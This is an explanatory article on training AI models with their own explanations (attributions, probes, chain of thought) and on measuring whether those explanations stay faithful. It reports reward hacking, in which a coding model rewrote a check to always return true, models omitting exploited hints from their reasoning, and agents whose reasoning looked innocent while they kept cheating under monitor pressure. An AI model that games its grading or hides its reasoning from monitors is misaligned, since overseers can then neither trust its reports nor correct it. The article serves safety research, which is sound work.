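# Training AI models on their own explanations, and whether the explanations stay faithful

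## What explanations are, and how they enter training

An explanation of an AI model's output is an account of how the model arrived at it. Such accounts are hard to produce because a modern model is a neural network with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, and nobody wrote down what any of them is for. Researchers have developed several methods for explaining outputs, and at first they used them only to learn about a model, without changing it. Developers now also use explanations to change models, by penalising a model for relying on the wrong features, rewarding reasoning that looks honest, or discarding outputs whose explanations look suspicious. This can raise accuracy and reduce misbehaviour, but it can also teach a model to produce good-looking explanations that no longer match what it computes.

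### Attributions, probes and written reasoning

*Explanation signal* is a general name for any readout meant to show how a model reached its output. Three kinds matter here.

An *attribution* gives each feature of the input a score for how much it influenced the output. If a model labels a film review as negative, an attribution might give 0.8 to the word "tedious", 0.1 to "overlong" and almost nothing to the director's name. Colouring each word by its score produces a heat map.

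A *probe* is a small classifier that detects a concept in the model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. Often it just computes *p* = σ(*w*·*h* + *b*), where *h* is the list of activations at one layer, σ maps the weighted sum to a value between 0 and 1, and researchers fit *w* and *b* on labelled examples. To build a deception probe, they might record activations while a model writes true statements and while it writes false ones on instruction, then fit the weights that best separate the two sets. A score of 0.95 on a new conversation would flag probable deception, but it would show only that the activations contain information about deception, not that the model uses it.

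The *chain of thought* (CoT) is the reasoning text a model writes before its answer. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) describes an OpenAI model that was asked to repair a small code repository. The model wrote in its CoT that the tests checked only a certain function and that a genuine solution would be hard, and it raised the option to "fudge". It then made the checking function return "true" in every case. This is *reward hacking*, which means earning reward by exploiting a flaw in the task or its grading instead of doing the task. Another language model that was reading the CoT detected the hack. A model or classifier that reads an explanation signal to detect misbehaviour is called a *monitor*.

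### Faithful, plausible, monitorable

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguished two qualities that earlier research on language processing had often conflated. *Faithfulness* is how accurately an explanation reflects the computation that produced the output. *Plausibility* is how convincing the explanation looks to a reader, whether or not it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system whose heat maps highlight random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users make better decisions with this system because they can recognize a bad answer by its odd-looking heat map, even though none of the heat maps accurately reflect the model's computation.

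Jacovi and Goldberg concluded that people should not judge faithfulness by looking at explanations, because anyone who could tell whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and not need the explanation. For the same reason, nobody can supply a set of explanations known to be faithful. A developer who trains a model on explanations that people wrote or approved is therefore training for plausibility, and any gain in faithfulness is a by-product. Jacovi and Goldberg also called complete faithfulness a "unicorn", because an explanation simplifies the computation and so loses information. They asked researchers to measure the degree of faithfulness for a given model, task or region of inputs.

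Baker and colleagues found even the graded notion hard to apply, because nobody can establish what the true reasoning process was. They instead defined faithfulness with respect to a particular property of the model's behaviour, *v*, such as whether a coding agent tampered with its tests. The reasoning, *z*, is faithful with respect to *v* if it contains all the information needed to predict *v*. Statisticians call such a *z* a sufficient statistic. Formally, *P*(*v* | *z*, *a*) = *P*(*v* | *z*), where *a* is the model's activations. This means that for someone who has extracted everything in *z*, seeing the activations as well would not improve the prediction. Reasoning can therefore be faithful about tampering even if it omits why the agent preferred one software library to another, since a monitor for tampering doesn't need that information.

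Guan and colleagues at OpenAI define *monitorability* as "a monitor's ability to accurately predict a specified property of an ...", and *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) adopts their wording. Because this definition depends on the monitor, monitorability can also fail when the information is present in what the monitor sees, but in a form it cannot read. Baker and colleagues give the example of a model that reasons in French and a monitor that understands only English.

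Unfaithful reasoning and illegible reasoning are hard to tell apart from outside. If a monitor predicts *v* accurately, the reasoning is both faithful about *v* and legible to that monitor. If one monitor fails and another succeeds, the problem is legibility. If every monitor fails, the information may be missing, or it may be there in a form that none of them can read. Poor legibility already occurs in practice. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) cites an OpenAI incident report that printed plain-language translations beside excerpts of its agents' reasoning, presumably because readers could not follow the original.

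### Four routes into training

The mildest route is *text in the prompt*. A developer computes attributions for some solved examples, adds the words they mark as important to the prompt, and has the model attempt new cases. The model's weights don't change, so its later explanations don't either, unless the developer then trains on the results.

A *differentiable loss term* acts on the weights directly. Training normally adjusts weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures error on the task. The developer adds a second quantity that measures what is wrong with the explanation:

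*L* = *L*<sub>task</sub> + λ·*L*<sub>explanation</sub>

For an image classifier, *L*<sub>explanation</sub> could be the sum of squared attributions on pixels a person has marked as background. Calculus then gives the direction to change each weight to lower the combined loss. A probe's score can be used the same way, since it is a smooth function of the activations. The factor λ sets the *optimization pressure*, the degree to which training favours some explanations over others.

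Training with a *scalar reward* does not require differentiating through the explanation. In reinforcement learning, the model produces many attempts, each attempt is scored with a single number, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. The number might be the task score minus a penalty whenever a monitor objects to the reasoning. Because training uses only the number, the monitor can be another language model that reads text. Developers often add a *KL penalty*, a term that keeps the model's outputs close to the starting model's. When Baker and colleagues trained a coding agent against a monitor in this way, the agent's reasoning came to look innocent, but it continued reward hacking. *Obfuscation* is a change that stops an explanation signal from revealing a behaviour while the behaviour continues.

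*Selection* is the least obvious way explanations enter training. The developer discards samples that a monitor flags, or fixes training environments where the monitor has caught cheating. The reasoning is never penalized, but it still comes under some pressure. If the model describes an exploit in its reasoning, the developer can find and fix it, while an exploit the model never mentions keeps earning reward and becomes more common. Baker and colleagues, who used their monitor's flags to fix environments during a real training run, described the resulting pressure as very slight and had found no evidence that it did harm.

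A developer who avoids all four routes can still alter the reasoning. The same weights produce the reasoning and the final answer, so training that grades only the answer may also change the reasoning. This effect is called *spillover*.

The worry about every route comes from Goodhart's law, which says that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. Baker and colleagues give the example of Hanoi in 1902, where the government tried to get rid of rats by paying a bounty for each tail, and residents began to farm rats. Similarly, a model trained against a monitor may learn to satisfy the monitor without improving in the way the developer intended. To find out whether it has improved, the developer needs a *held-out check*, a measure of behaviour or explanation that training never used.

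### How researchers test faithfulness

Nobody can directly observe a model's true reasoning process, so tests of faithfulness rely on its behaviour. An experimenter changes something and checks whether the output changes as the explanation implies.

For attributions, the usual change is deletion. Let *x* be the input, *y* the model's answer and *r* the features that the attribution ranks highest. Two scores, comprehensiveness and sufficiency, compare the model's confidence before and after:

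comprehensiveness = *p*(*y* | *x*) − *p*(*y* | *x* without *r*)

sufficiency = *p*(*y* | *x*) − *p*(*y* | *r* alone)

If the attribution is right, removing *r* should affect the model's prediction a lot, and keeping only *r* should affect it little. Jacovi and Goldberg note that this test assumes each part of the input contributes independently of the rest. That assumption can fail when a review contains both "tedious" and "dull", because deleting either word alone may not change the prediction even though the model relies on both.

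Written reasoning allows a similar operation. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham and colleagues cut a model's reasoning short after each sentence and asked for the answer at that point. If the answer has stopped changing, that suggests the remaining text is post-hoc, written after the model had reached its conclusion. They noted that post-hoc reasoning can still be accurate, and that reasoning that does drive the answer can still misdescribe how the model reached it. Davies and Bearman list two ways the latter can happen. The model may need the extra computation that writing provides while the words describe something else, or it may carry information in word choices that no ordinary reader would notice. No single test covers every failure. Interventions on the reasoning test for the mismatch between words and computation, while rewording the reasoning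 exposes information hidden in word choices, because performance drops when the exact wording is lost.

Experimenters rarely know what caused a model's answer, but they can create a known cause by planting a hint. The model answers a question twice, once without the hint and once with a hint towards a particular option. If the hint changes the answer, the experimenter checks whether the model's reasoning mentions it. The test covers only influences that someone thought to plant. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) add in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that such tests become less informative as models improve and fewer of them are swayed by the hints.

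Their own test asks whether an explanation helps an observer predict the model. A model judges, say, whether a patient has heart disease and explains the verdict. A second model sees the verdict and must predict what the first will answer for a similar patient, once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

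NSG stands for normalized simulatability gain. If the explanation raises the observer's accuracy from 70% to 79%, the score is 0.09/0.30, or 30%. The altered cases are real records that differ from the original in at most two features, which avoids the odd inputs that random deletion creates. A good score doesn't prove that the explanation describes the model's actual mechanism, because the explanation could describe a different rule that happens to match the model's behaviour on nearby cases.

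Chance affects all of these comparisons. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that the same model can give different answers and explanations for an identical input, so a single changed answer proves little. Careful studies therefore sample each question many times.

### The level before any training on explanations

A claim that training has reduced faithfulness compares it with a starting level, which was never perfect. Attributions had known faults by 2020. Jacovi and Goldberg cite work by Wiegreffe and Pinter, who trained models that mimicked another model's decisions while giving different explanations for them. There is more evidence of faults in written reasoning.

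In 2025 Anthropic ran the hint test on two reasoning models, its own Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1, using multiple-choice questions. Some hints were neutral, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured option A, and others were troubling, such as a message that the model had gained unauthorised access to the answer. Some hints pointed to the right option and some to a wrong one. Among answers that relied on the hint, Claude's reasoning mentioned it 25% of the time and R1's 39%. For the class of hints that included unauthorised access, the figures were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1. Unfaithful reasoning was longer on average than faithful reasoning, so brevity does not explain the omissions.

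Anthropic then trained an earlier snapshot of Claude on hard mathematics and coding problems, grading only the results. Faithfulness rose at first, then levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another. In another experiment, the researchers rewarded wrong answers that matched a planted hint. The model learned to exploit the hint in over 99% of cases, but in most of the test environments it mentioned the exploit in its reasoning less than 2% of the time, even though the training did not penalise it for mentioning the hint. Anthropic acknowledged that the set-up was contrived and that the questions were easy enough to answer without written reasoning. On a harder task, the model might have to write out the reasons it actually relies on.

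Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, tested models without hints. They took 4,834 pairs of questions that reverse each other, such as whether X is south of Y and whether Y is south of X, and sampled ten answers to each question from 15 frontier models and one pretrained baseline. A consistent model would answer Yes to one question and No to the other. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked whether the Ajay River in India lies south of a salt flat in Argentina, compared their hemispheres and correctly answered No. Asked the reverse, it ignored hemispheres, argued that "south of" means little between continents, and answered No again in 126 of 200 runs.

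The researchers counted a pair as unfaithful only if accuracy on its two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points and the errors followed the model's general lean towards Yes or No on that type of question. The share of unfaithful pairs was 13.49% for OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, 0.37% for DeepSeek R1 and 0.04%, or two pairs, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking. Probes could partly predict the lean from the model's activations before the reasoning began, which is evidence against the innocent explanation that rewording a question changes which facts the model recalls.

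Claude 3.7 Sonnet omits the cause of its answer in three quarters of cases on one test and shows almost no unfaithfulness on the other. The denominators explain much of the gap. Anthropic looked only at answers that a hint had demonstrably swayed, whereas Arcuschin and colleagues counted every pair, including the great majority on which no bias was at work. The first figure measures how often reasoning conceals an influence that is present, and the second measures how often a particular influence appears in ordinary questions, so a "baseline" means little unless the test is named.

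Both studies used models that are now several generations old. The rates reported in 2026 are higher in some cases but vary at least as much. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) repeated the hint test on 12 models with published weights and found that they acknowledged the hint in 39.7% to 89.9% of the relevant cases. Training method and model family predicted the rate better than size did. Young also found that scoring the same outputs with a different classifier changed the rate by up to 12.9 percentage points, so an apparent drop of ten points between two studies could come from the scoring alone.

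Most hint tests put the hint in the user's message. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) also delivered it through a tool, the way an AI agent might come across a user's politics in a batch of emails. It set a stricter standard too, requiring the reasoning to record a decision to tailor the answer, whereas earlier tests had accepted a passing mention of the hint. All 15 models recorded that decision in their reasoning less often when the hint came through a tool, by 8 to 77 percentage points. A monitor that read both the reasoning and the answers of eight of these models reached an AUC of only 0.71 to 0.73. (AUC measures how well a detector ranks bad cases above good ones; 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect.) When the hint came through a tool, the monitor did not do detectably better with the reasoning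 and answers than with the answers alone.

Mayne and colleagues report more encouraging results. Across 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, reading a model's explanations gave other models 11% to 37% of the possible improvement in predicting its answers. These explanations helped more than ones that other models, even stronger ones, wrote for the same answers, which suggests that a model's explanations of itself draw on information an outsider lacks. Yet roughly 5% to 15% of explanations led all five predicting models to the wrong answer. In a traffic dilemma with four men on one side and four women on the other, for example, GPT-5.2 justified staying on course by a principle of not taking active measures, but it swerved when the men and women were swapped.

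For the newest commercial models, the public evidence comes mainly from their developers. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning. According to Davies and Bearman, Google DeepMind describes Gemini 4 Argon as harder to monitor than earlier models though still legible, while Anthropic's audits find unfaithful reasoning in models across its range, but less of it in the more powerful ones. A drop in monitorability between generations does not by itself show that training on explanations caused it. GPT-6 Astra can also complete far more tasks without written reasoning, which leaves less for a monitor to read. Separating the causes requires running the same tests on the same model before and after the training in question. Davies and Bearman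 ask developers to publish faithfulness scores from before and after post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into a product, using tests for each known kind of failure. As of October 2026, no leading developer had published such a complete set of scores.

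## The case for attributions as supervision, in the loss and in the prompt

A model can give the right answers for the wrong reasons. *Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017) cites a model that predicted which pneumonia patients would have to return to hospital. It had learned that asthma lowered the risk, although asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. Asthmatic patients in the records had done well because hospitals had given them better care from the start. A hospital that used the model to set priorities would have given low priority to some of the patients in most danger.

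More records of the same kind would not have helped, because the misleading rule that asthma is a good sign fits them as well as a sound rule does. Attributions let a doctor discover that the model uses this rule, which the doctor can see at once is wrong. A penalty on those attributions can then discourage the model from using it. Supporters argue that this practice gives the model information that the labels lack.

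Ross and colleagues showed that marking pixels as irrelevant can change which rule a network learns. They used tiny coloured images that could be classified perfectly by either of two rules. One rule was that the four corner pixels matched, and the other was that the three top-middle pixels all differed. Their network learned the corner rule every time, but when they marked the corners as irrelevant, it learned the other rule. This took about 1,000 annotated images, or 5% of the data, though 50 were enough if every training batch included some of them. Annotation also reduced the amount of data needed. With every pixel except the corners marked as irrelevant, the network reached 95% accuracy from fewer than 100 examples, compared with almost 10,000 without annotation.

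### A penalty on gradients

The loss that Ross and colleagues minimized has three terms:

*L* = Σ<sub>n</sub>Σ<sub>k</sub> −*y*<sub>nk</sub> log *ŷ*<sub>nk</sub> + λ₁ Σ<sub>n</sub>Σ<sub>d</sub> (*A*<sub>nd</sub> · ∂/∂*x*<sub>nd</sub> Σ<sub>k</sub> log *ŷ*<sub>nk</sub>)² + λ₂ Σ<sub>i</sub> θ<sub>i</sub>²

The first term is the prediction error. *y*<sub>nk</sub> is 1 if example *n* belongs to class *k* and 0 otherwise, and *ŷ*<sub>nk</sub> is the probability the model assigns to that class. The term grows as the probability assigned to the correct class falls.

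The second term is the penalty on reasons. *A*<sub>nd</sub> is 1 if an annotator marked feature *d* of example *n* as irrelevant, and 0 otherwise. The derivative, called the input gradient, measures how quickly the model's log probabilities change as that feature changes. A steep gradient therefore raises the loss only if the feature is marked. The third term is a standard penalty that discourages large weights, θ, to keep the model's output from changing too abruptly.

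The penalty discourages reliance on irrelevant features but does not reward reliance on relevant ones, because nobody knows in advance how large their gradients should be. The penalty is also soft, so the model can still use a feature that an annotator mistakenly marked as irrelevant. Developers usually choose a factor such as λ₁ by testing accuracy on data held back from training, but that data often contains the same misleading feature. Ross and colleagues instead raised λ₁ until the first two terms of the loss were of similar size.

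Their best-known test used handwritten digits. They placed a small grey square in a random corner of each image. The square's shade revealed the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. An ordinary network scored 99.6% on the training images and 55% on the test images. With the penalty on the squares, test accuracy rose to about 96%, the level of a network trained on clean digits. In another test they joined measurements of iris flowers to measurements of tumours, so that either set could predict the label. Removing the flower measurements from the test data lowered average accuracy from 92% to 81% without the penalty, but left it almost unchanged with the penalty.

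The method can also help when no one knows which features are misleading. Ross and colleagues trained a network, marked the features with the largest gradients as irrelevant, and trained another. They repeated the process to produce a series of models for an expert to choose from. On the altered digits, the second model matched the clean baseline.

### Penalizing combinations of features

Some shortcuts cannot be isolated to particular pixels. If every 3 is red and every 7 is blue, an annotator cannot mark the colour as irrelevant without also marking the digit. *Interpretations are Useful* (Rieger, Singh and colleagues, 2019) therefore penalizes a different attribution, called contextual decomposition, which splits the model's score for a class into β, the contribution of a chosen group of features, and γ, everything else. The developer sets a target for β, usually zero for a shortcut, and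 adds the distance between β and that target to the loss. Because β covers a whole group, the penalty can treat a combination of pixels differently from the same pixels individually.

For coloured digits, Rieger and colleagues penalized the contributions of single pixels, which carry colour but no shape. They then tested on digits with the colours inverted. An ordinary network scored 0.2%, as did one trained with the gradient penalty of Ross and colleagues. Their contextual decomposition penalty raised accuracy to 31.0%, compared with 10% for guessing. On the digits with grey squares, accuracy rose from 60.1% without either penalty to 97.2% with contextual decomposition and 99.0% with the gradient penalty.

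Rieger and colleagues also tested the new penalty on a shortcut that occurs naturally in medical data. In a widely used set of skin images, coloured patches appear beside about half of the harmless lesions but none of the cancerous ones. On test images without patches, the penalty raised AUC from 0.87 to 0.89. Discarding the training images that contained patches gave 0.88, so using attributions added little beyond knowing that the patches were a problem. The gradient penalty reduced AUC to 0.75, although memory limits had kept the researchers from tuning it widely.

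Annotators can also use an attribution target to increase a model's reliance on a feature. Rieger and colleagues trained a model to predict whether defendants would reoffend. Among those who did not reoffend, it recommended jail for 47% of Black defendants and 22% of white defendants. Hiding race from the model reduced the figure for Black defendants only to 44%. Encouraging the model to use race, together with its interactions with features such as age, reduced the two figures to 39% and 20% and left overall accuracy about the same. The annotator supplied a view about how the decision should work, which they could not have expressed by deleting a column from the data.

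Contextual decomposition needs custom rules for each type of layer, which *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019) identifies as an obstacle for attention-based networks, a family that includes today's language models. The value of such supervision depends partly on how much the labels already provide. *Learning with Explanation Constraints* (2023) reports that, in experiments on a small network, constraints taken from a noisy classifier helped when labels were scarce and made no difference when they were plentiful.

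### Attributions in the prompt

Computing gradients through a very large language model takes a lot of compute, and outsiders often cannot do it. *Post Hoc Explanations of Language Models Can Improve Language Models* (Krishna, Ma and colleagues, 2023) instead puts attributions from a smaller model into the large model's prompt. The method, AMPLIFY, starts with labelled examples that the large model got wrong. A much smaller model, such as GPT-2, also attempts them, and the method keeps those it gets wrong with the most confidence. AMPLIFY then computes which words in each example push the small model towards the correct label, and puts the five highest-scoring words into a sentence that describes them as important clues to the correct answer. The large model reads the examples with these sentences and then attempts new questions.

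Averaged over seven tasks, GPT-3.5 scored 60.8% when the prompt contained only examples and answers, 62.9% when it also included human-written reasoning for each example, and 72.7% with AMPLIFY. GPT-3 rose from 56.8% to 67.2%. The largest gains came on language tasks such as recognizing sarcasm, where GPT-3.5 went from 75.0% to 91.6%. Nearly all the scores that Krishna and colleagues measured on that task, including these two, are multiples of 1/36, which suggests that the test set had 36 questions and that GPT-3.5 answered six more of them correctly. On school mathematics problems, AMPLIFY did worse than human-written reasoning, scoring 27.4% against 43.5%, as one would expect if key words are a poor substitute for working through the steps.

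The attributions behind these gains need not describe how the large model answers. They come from a different, smaller model, and they concern the solved examples in the prompt rather than the new question. They do not explain the small model's own answers either, because AMPLIFY computes them for the correct label on examples that the small model got wrong. The attributions evidently worked as hints about the task, since key words from GPT-2 raised GPT-3.5's score on the sarcasm task to 88.8%, even though GPT-2 without extra training scored only 38.8%, worse than chance.

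Two of Krishna and colleagues' comparisons support this reading. GPT-3.5 averaged 69.7% when they chose the examples whose attributions were most faithful to the small model, three points below the usual method. It averaged 62.0% when they chose examples at random, barely above the 60.8% for prompts without any key words. Much of the improvement therefore depended on which examples the prompt contained. They did not test the same difficult examples without the key words, which would have shown how much the attributions contributed.

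The large model may also copy the format and name key words for its own answer. In one question, a machine short-circuits when two wires touch its battery, and only the red wire was never supposed to touch it. Asked whether the red wire caused the short circuit, GPT-3.5 answered correctly with AMPLIFY and listed phrases such as "never supposed" as clues. The model may have relied on those phrases to answer, or it may have filled in a template. The higher score can't show which happened, but a deletion test could help.

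*Self-AMPLIFY* (2024) closes one of the gaps by computing the explanations from the same model that will read the prompt. The explanations are still about solved examples, and in the version that uses written reasoning, the model is given the correct answer before it explains. Even if an explanation perfectly described how the model handled those examples, it might not describe what the model does on the next one.

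### A shortcut with a gradient of zero

Ross and colleagues reasoned that if explanations faithfully describe a model, correcting the explanations should correct the model. They called input gradients "necessarily faithful", which is true in a narrow sense, because a gradient gives the exact slope of the model's output at one point. But that slope does not determine how the output responds to a large change in a feature.

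Suppose a spurious feature *s* is always either 0 or 1. It might record whether a scan carries a hospital's tag. Suppose also that the model's score depends on it through

*g*(*s*) = 3*s*² − 2*s*³

The gradient is *g*′(*s*) = 6*s* − 6*s*², which is 0 at both *s* = 0 and *s* = 1. Every example in the data has one of those two values, so the penalty is zero however large the developer makes λ₁. Yet the model relies completely on the tag, because adding it moves the score from *g*(0) = 0 to *g*(1) = 1. The curve climbs only between the two values of *s*, where there are no examples, and its slope peaks at 1.5 when *s* = 0.5.

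Penalizing the gradients of log probabilities, as Ross and colleagues did, makes no difference. By the chain rule, the gradient of anything computed from *g*(*s*) contains the factor *g*′(*s*), which is still zero. Minimizing the prediction error also pushes the model toward this solution if the tag predicts the label in the training data.

*Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (Heo, Piratla and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar failure in a small network with two input features, one of them irrelevant. After training with a gradient penalty, the boundary between the classes was flat with respect to the irrelevant feature near every training point but curved in between. The paper also proves that in Gaussian process regression, a simpler kind of model, changing the irrelevant feature can still change the output even if the gradient is zero at every training point, unless the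 whole function is very smooth. A stronger penalty on the weights provides that smoothness, and it straightened the boundary in the small network. But it also limits how sharply the model can respond to relevant features, so it can reduce accuracy.

The example shows that a gradient penalty can fail completely, but not that it usually does. The penalty worked on the digits with grey squares, plausibly because the squares came in ten shades, so a network would have needed a curve that was flat at ten values instead of two. Ross and colleagues also acknowledged that gradients can be zero far from the boundary between classes. The risk of failure is greatest for features that are either present or absent, including many of the tags and patches that developers most want to remove.

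### Whether better attributions bring better generalization

If correcting attributions corrects the model, then the models whose attributions improve most should also be the most accurate when the shortcut stops working. Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) tested this assumption in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*. They first made synthetic images in which a network had to distinguish one cross from two. In the training images, the position of a small box in a corner indicated the right answer, and in the test images it indicated the wrong one. On these images the assumption held, and networks with better attributions were generally more accurate.

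They then turned to chest X-rays. For one task, detecting an enlarged heart, 90% of the sick patients in the training data came from one source and 10% from another, and the test data reversed these proportions. For the other, detecting pneumonia, they did the same with the direction from which the X-ray was taken. Doctors had marked the affected regions in the pneumonia images. Two training methods penalized gradients outside these marks. A third trained the network only on images with everything outside the marks scrambled, and two more encouraged the network to represent the full and scrambled versions of an image similarly. The table gives the pneumonia results. Overlap runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well the pixels with the highest gradients match the doctors' marks.

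| Training method | AUC on reversed test data | Overlap with doctors' marks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Gradient penalty of Ross and colleagues | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| GradMask, a related gradient penalty | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| Scrambled surroundings | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| Similar representations, enforced by a second network | 0.62 | 0.10 |
| Similar representations, enforced directly | 0.68 | 0.08 |

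The method with the best attributions classified no better than chance, and the best classifier had worse attributions than a model trained the ordinary way. On the heart task, GradMask raised AUC from 0.70 to 0.74 and overlap from 0.40 to 0.57. Scrambling the surroundings raised AUC further, to 0.77, but overlap fell to 0.38. When neither source was linked to disease, no method gave a meaningful gain on either task, and some did harm.

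These results may mean that the attributions misrepresent what the networks use, as in the worked example, or that the marks are the wrong correction. X-rays from two sources can differ across the whole image, including inside the region the doctors marked, so a network could use only that region and still recognize the source. Viviano and colleagues allowed for this possibility, and cautioned that they had studied small medical datasets with extreme shifts between training and test data. Either explanation weakens the case for judging a corrected model by its heat maps.

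Heo, Joo and Moon (2019) showed more directly, in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, that further training can radically change an image classifier's attributions while its accuracy falls by only about two percentage points. A deletion test on one altered network indicated that it still relied on much the same parts of the image as before. Unlike a developer who penalizes shortcuts, they were trying to produce misleading explanations, but both add a term for the explanation to the ordinary loss. Nothing in the combined loss requires a change in the explanation to come from a change in what the model relies on.

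### Changing the feature instead of measuring its slope

Supporters of attribution penalties can accept the worked example and replace the gradient with a larger change. Heo and colleagues, in their 2023 work, kept the annotator's marks but used them to alter the input:

*L* = Σ<sub>n</sub> [ ℓ(*f*(*x*<sub>n</sub>), *y*<sub>n</sub>) + α · max ℓ(*f*(*x*<sub>n</sub> + ε·*m*<sub>n</sub>), *y*<sub>n</sub>) ]

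The first part is the usual prediction error on example *n*. In the second, *m*<sub>n</sub> selects the features that the annotator marked as irrelevant, and ε changes each of them by up to κ. The maximum is taken over these changes, so the second part uses the one that damages the prediction most. The loss stays low only if the model's answer remains correct when the irrelevant features change.

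The loss exposes the shortcut only if the limit κ is large enough. With κ = 1, the changes in the worked example include adding or removing the tag, which moves the score by 1. With κ = 0.1, the largest change from *s* = 0 moves the score only to *g*(0.1) = 0.028, and the shortcut remains almost unchanged. Ross and colleagues had avoided altered inputs for a related reason: someone has to decide what counts as a sensible change in each domain. That is easy for a tag that is present or absent, but harder for the background of a photograph.

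Finding the worst change is also difficult when many features are irrelevant. Heo and colleagues tried random changes, an approximate search, and a calculation that guarantees an upper bound but works well only for small networks. They illustrate the weakness of random changes with a linear model that has one relevant but noisy feature and *D* irrelevant features that each reveal the answer exactly. Training with random noise on the irrelevant features gives the relevant feature a weight of *K*/(*K* + *D*), where a larger *K* means the relevant feature is less noisy. If *K* is 10, the weight is 50% with 10 irrelevant features but 1% with 990, because the independent noise averages out across the many copies of the answer.

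Gradient penalties do not depend on such a search, so Heo and colleagues combined the two approaches and report error rates 20% to 90% lower than those of the best earlier methods. The combination is probably the best reply to the worked example, because input changes test reliance directly and the gradient penalty helps when there are too many possible changes to try.

### Checking with a different attribution

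Another reply is to keep the gradient penalty and inspect the model with a method that training did not use. One such method is integrated gradients, which Suwal, Garg and colleagues (2025) define in *Smaller is Better*. It adds up the gradient along a straight path from a baseline input to the actual one. In the worked example, with a baseline of *s* = 0 and an input of *s* = 1, the attribution is the area under 6*s* − 6*s*² between 0 and 1, which is 3 − 2 = 1. This is the whole effect, which the ordinary gradient misses. If an input differs from the baseline in a single feature and that difference changes the output, the feature always gets a nonzero score. But an input with *s* = 0 matches this baseline, so *s* would score 0 even though the model relies on it there too.

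A check is more informative if it works on a different principle from the method used in training. When Heo and colleagues altered explanations in 2019, the changes partly carried over to other attribution methods, probably because those methods all used gradients in some form. Attributions that averaged gradients over many noisy copies of an image were much harder to alter. Bacha and George's method in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) differs more from these because it traces each prediction to particular regions of particular training images. They report that it exposed patch-based shortcuts that conventional attributions had not shown.

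### What the 2026 evidence shows

The fullest recent comparison is by Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*. They pasted pictures of clothing onto photographic backgrounds and planted one of three shortcuts: a coloured square in a corner, a type of background paired with each type of clothing, or a tint over the whole image. The shortcut matched the correct label in 50%, 80% or 95% of the training images. Because they had built the images, they could show a trained network the clothing alone or the shortcut alone and measure how well it classified each.

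The researchers used the outline of the clothing as the annotator's mark in two kinds of training. One penalized gradients that fell outside the outline or did not match it. The other changed the training data instead, most successfully by adding copies of each image showing only the clothing. In the main experiments, on an image network called ResNet18, the gradient penalties made explanations look much better. The share of the attribution that fell on the clothing rose by up to 14 percentage points on average, but accuracy with the shortcut scrambled rose by at most 1.6 points. Adding the clothing-only images raised that accuracy by up to 4.8 points but improved the explanations less. These estimates are generous because the researchers chose the strength of each penalty by its accuracy on the scrambled test images, which a developer facing an unknown shortcut would not have.

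The improvement in appearance was also partly specific to the attribution method used in training. It carried over well to other gradient-based attributions, but only weakly and inconsistently to three methods that remove parts of the image or fit a simpler model. A developer who checked the result only with a method similar to the one used in training would have overestimated the improvement.

Dembinsky and colleagues then used a deletion test to check whether the attributions remained faithful. The penalties made gradient-based attributions more faithful in some settings and less faithful in others, with no stable pattern. In one case, the researchers combined the penalties with the changes to the training data, and the shortcut was a corner square that matched the label 95% of the time. The network became more accurate when the shortcut was scrambled, relied more on the clothing and less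 on the square, and produced explanations that focused more on the clothing. Yet the explanations became less faithful under all six attribution methods. The researchers think training moved the explanations further towards the clothing than it moved the network, so the explanations understated how much the network still relied on the square. Before training, an attribution could score well on faithfulness because it highlighted the square.

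Other recent work also favours using people's reasons, but doesn't show that a gradient penalty is the best way to use them. *Machine Learning from Explanations* (2025) reports that, on three datasets with strong spurious features, its own way of training on given reasons outperformed both a gradient penalty and training without reasons. *GridVQA-X* (2026) describes using explanation-guided training to build test cases. One model answers questions about images from the positions of objects and another exploits planted shortcuts, so researchers can check whether an explanation method distinguishes the two.

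The clothing experiments are limited evidence because the tint covers the clothing as well as the background, so removing the background cannot remove it. In those experiments, the advantage of changing the data shrank and the gradient penalties became more competitive, though their gains were still small. Dembinsky and colleagues also tested only one attribution as a training signal, on artificial images. They do not reject attribution penalties in general, and they point to work on detecting cracks in materials, where the target explanation came from the physical stress around the crack's tip. Unlike an outline, which only shows where a person would look, such a target is based on knowledge of what causes the outcome.

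## The case for keeping reasoning monitors and probes out of training

When researchers plant a shortcut in test images, they can scramble it to check whether a classifier has improved as much as its heat maps have. Developers of AI agents, which write and run code with little supervision, rarely have such a test. Their best evidence of misbehaviour is often an explanation signal, and if training improves the signal without improving the behaviour, they can no longer rely on it to detect misbehaviour. Some researchers therefore argue that developers should use reasoning monitors and probes to check models but never to train them.

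### From a warning to a rule

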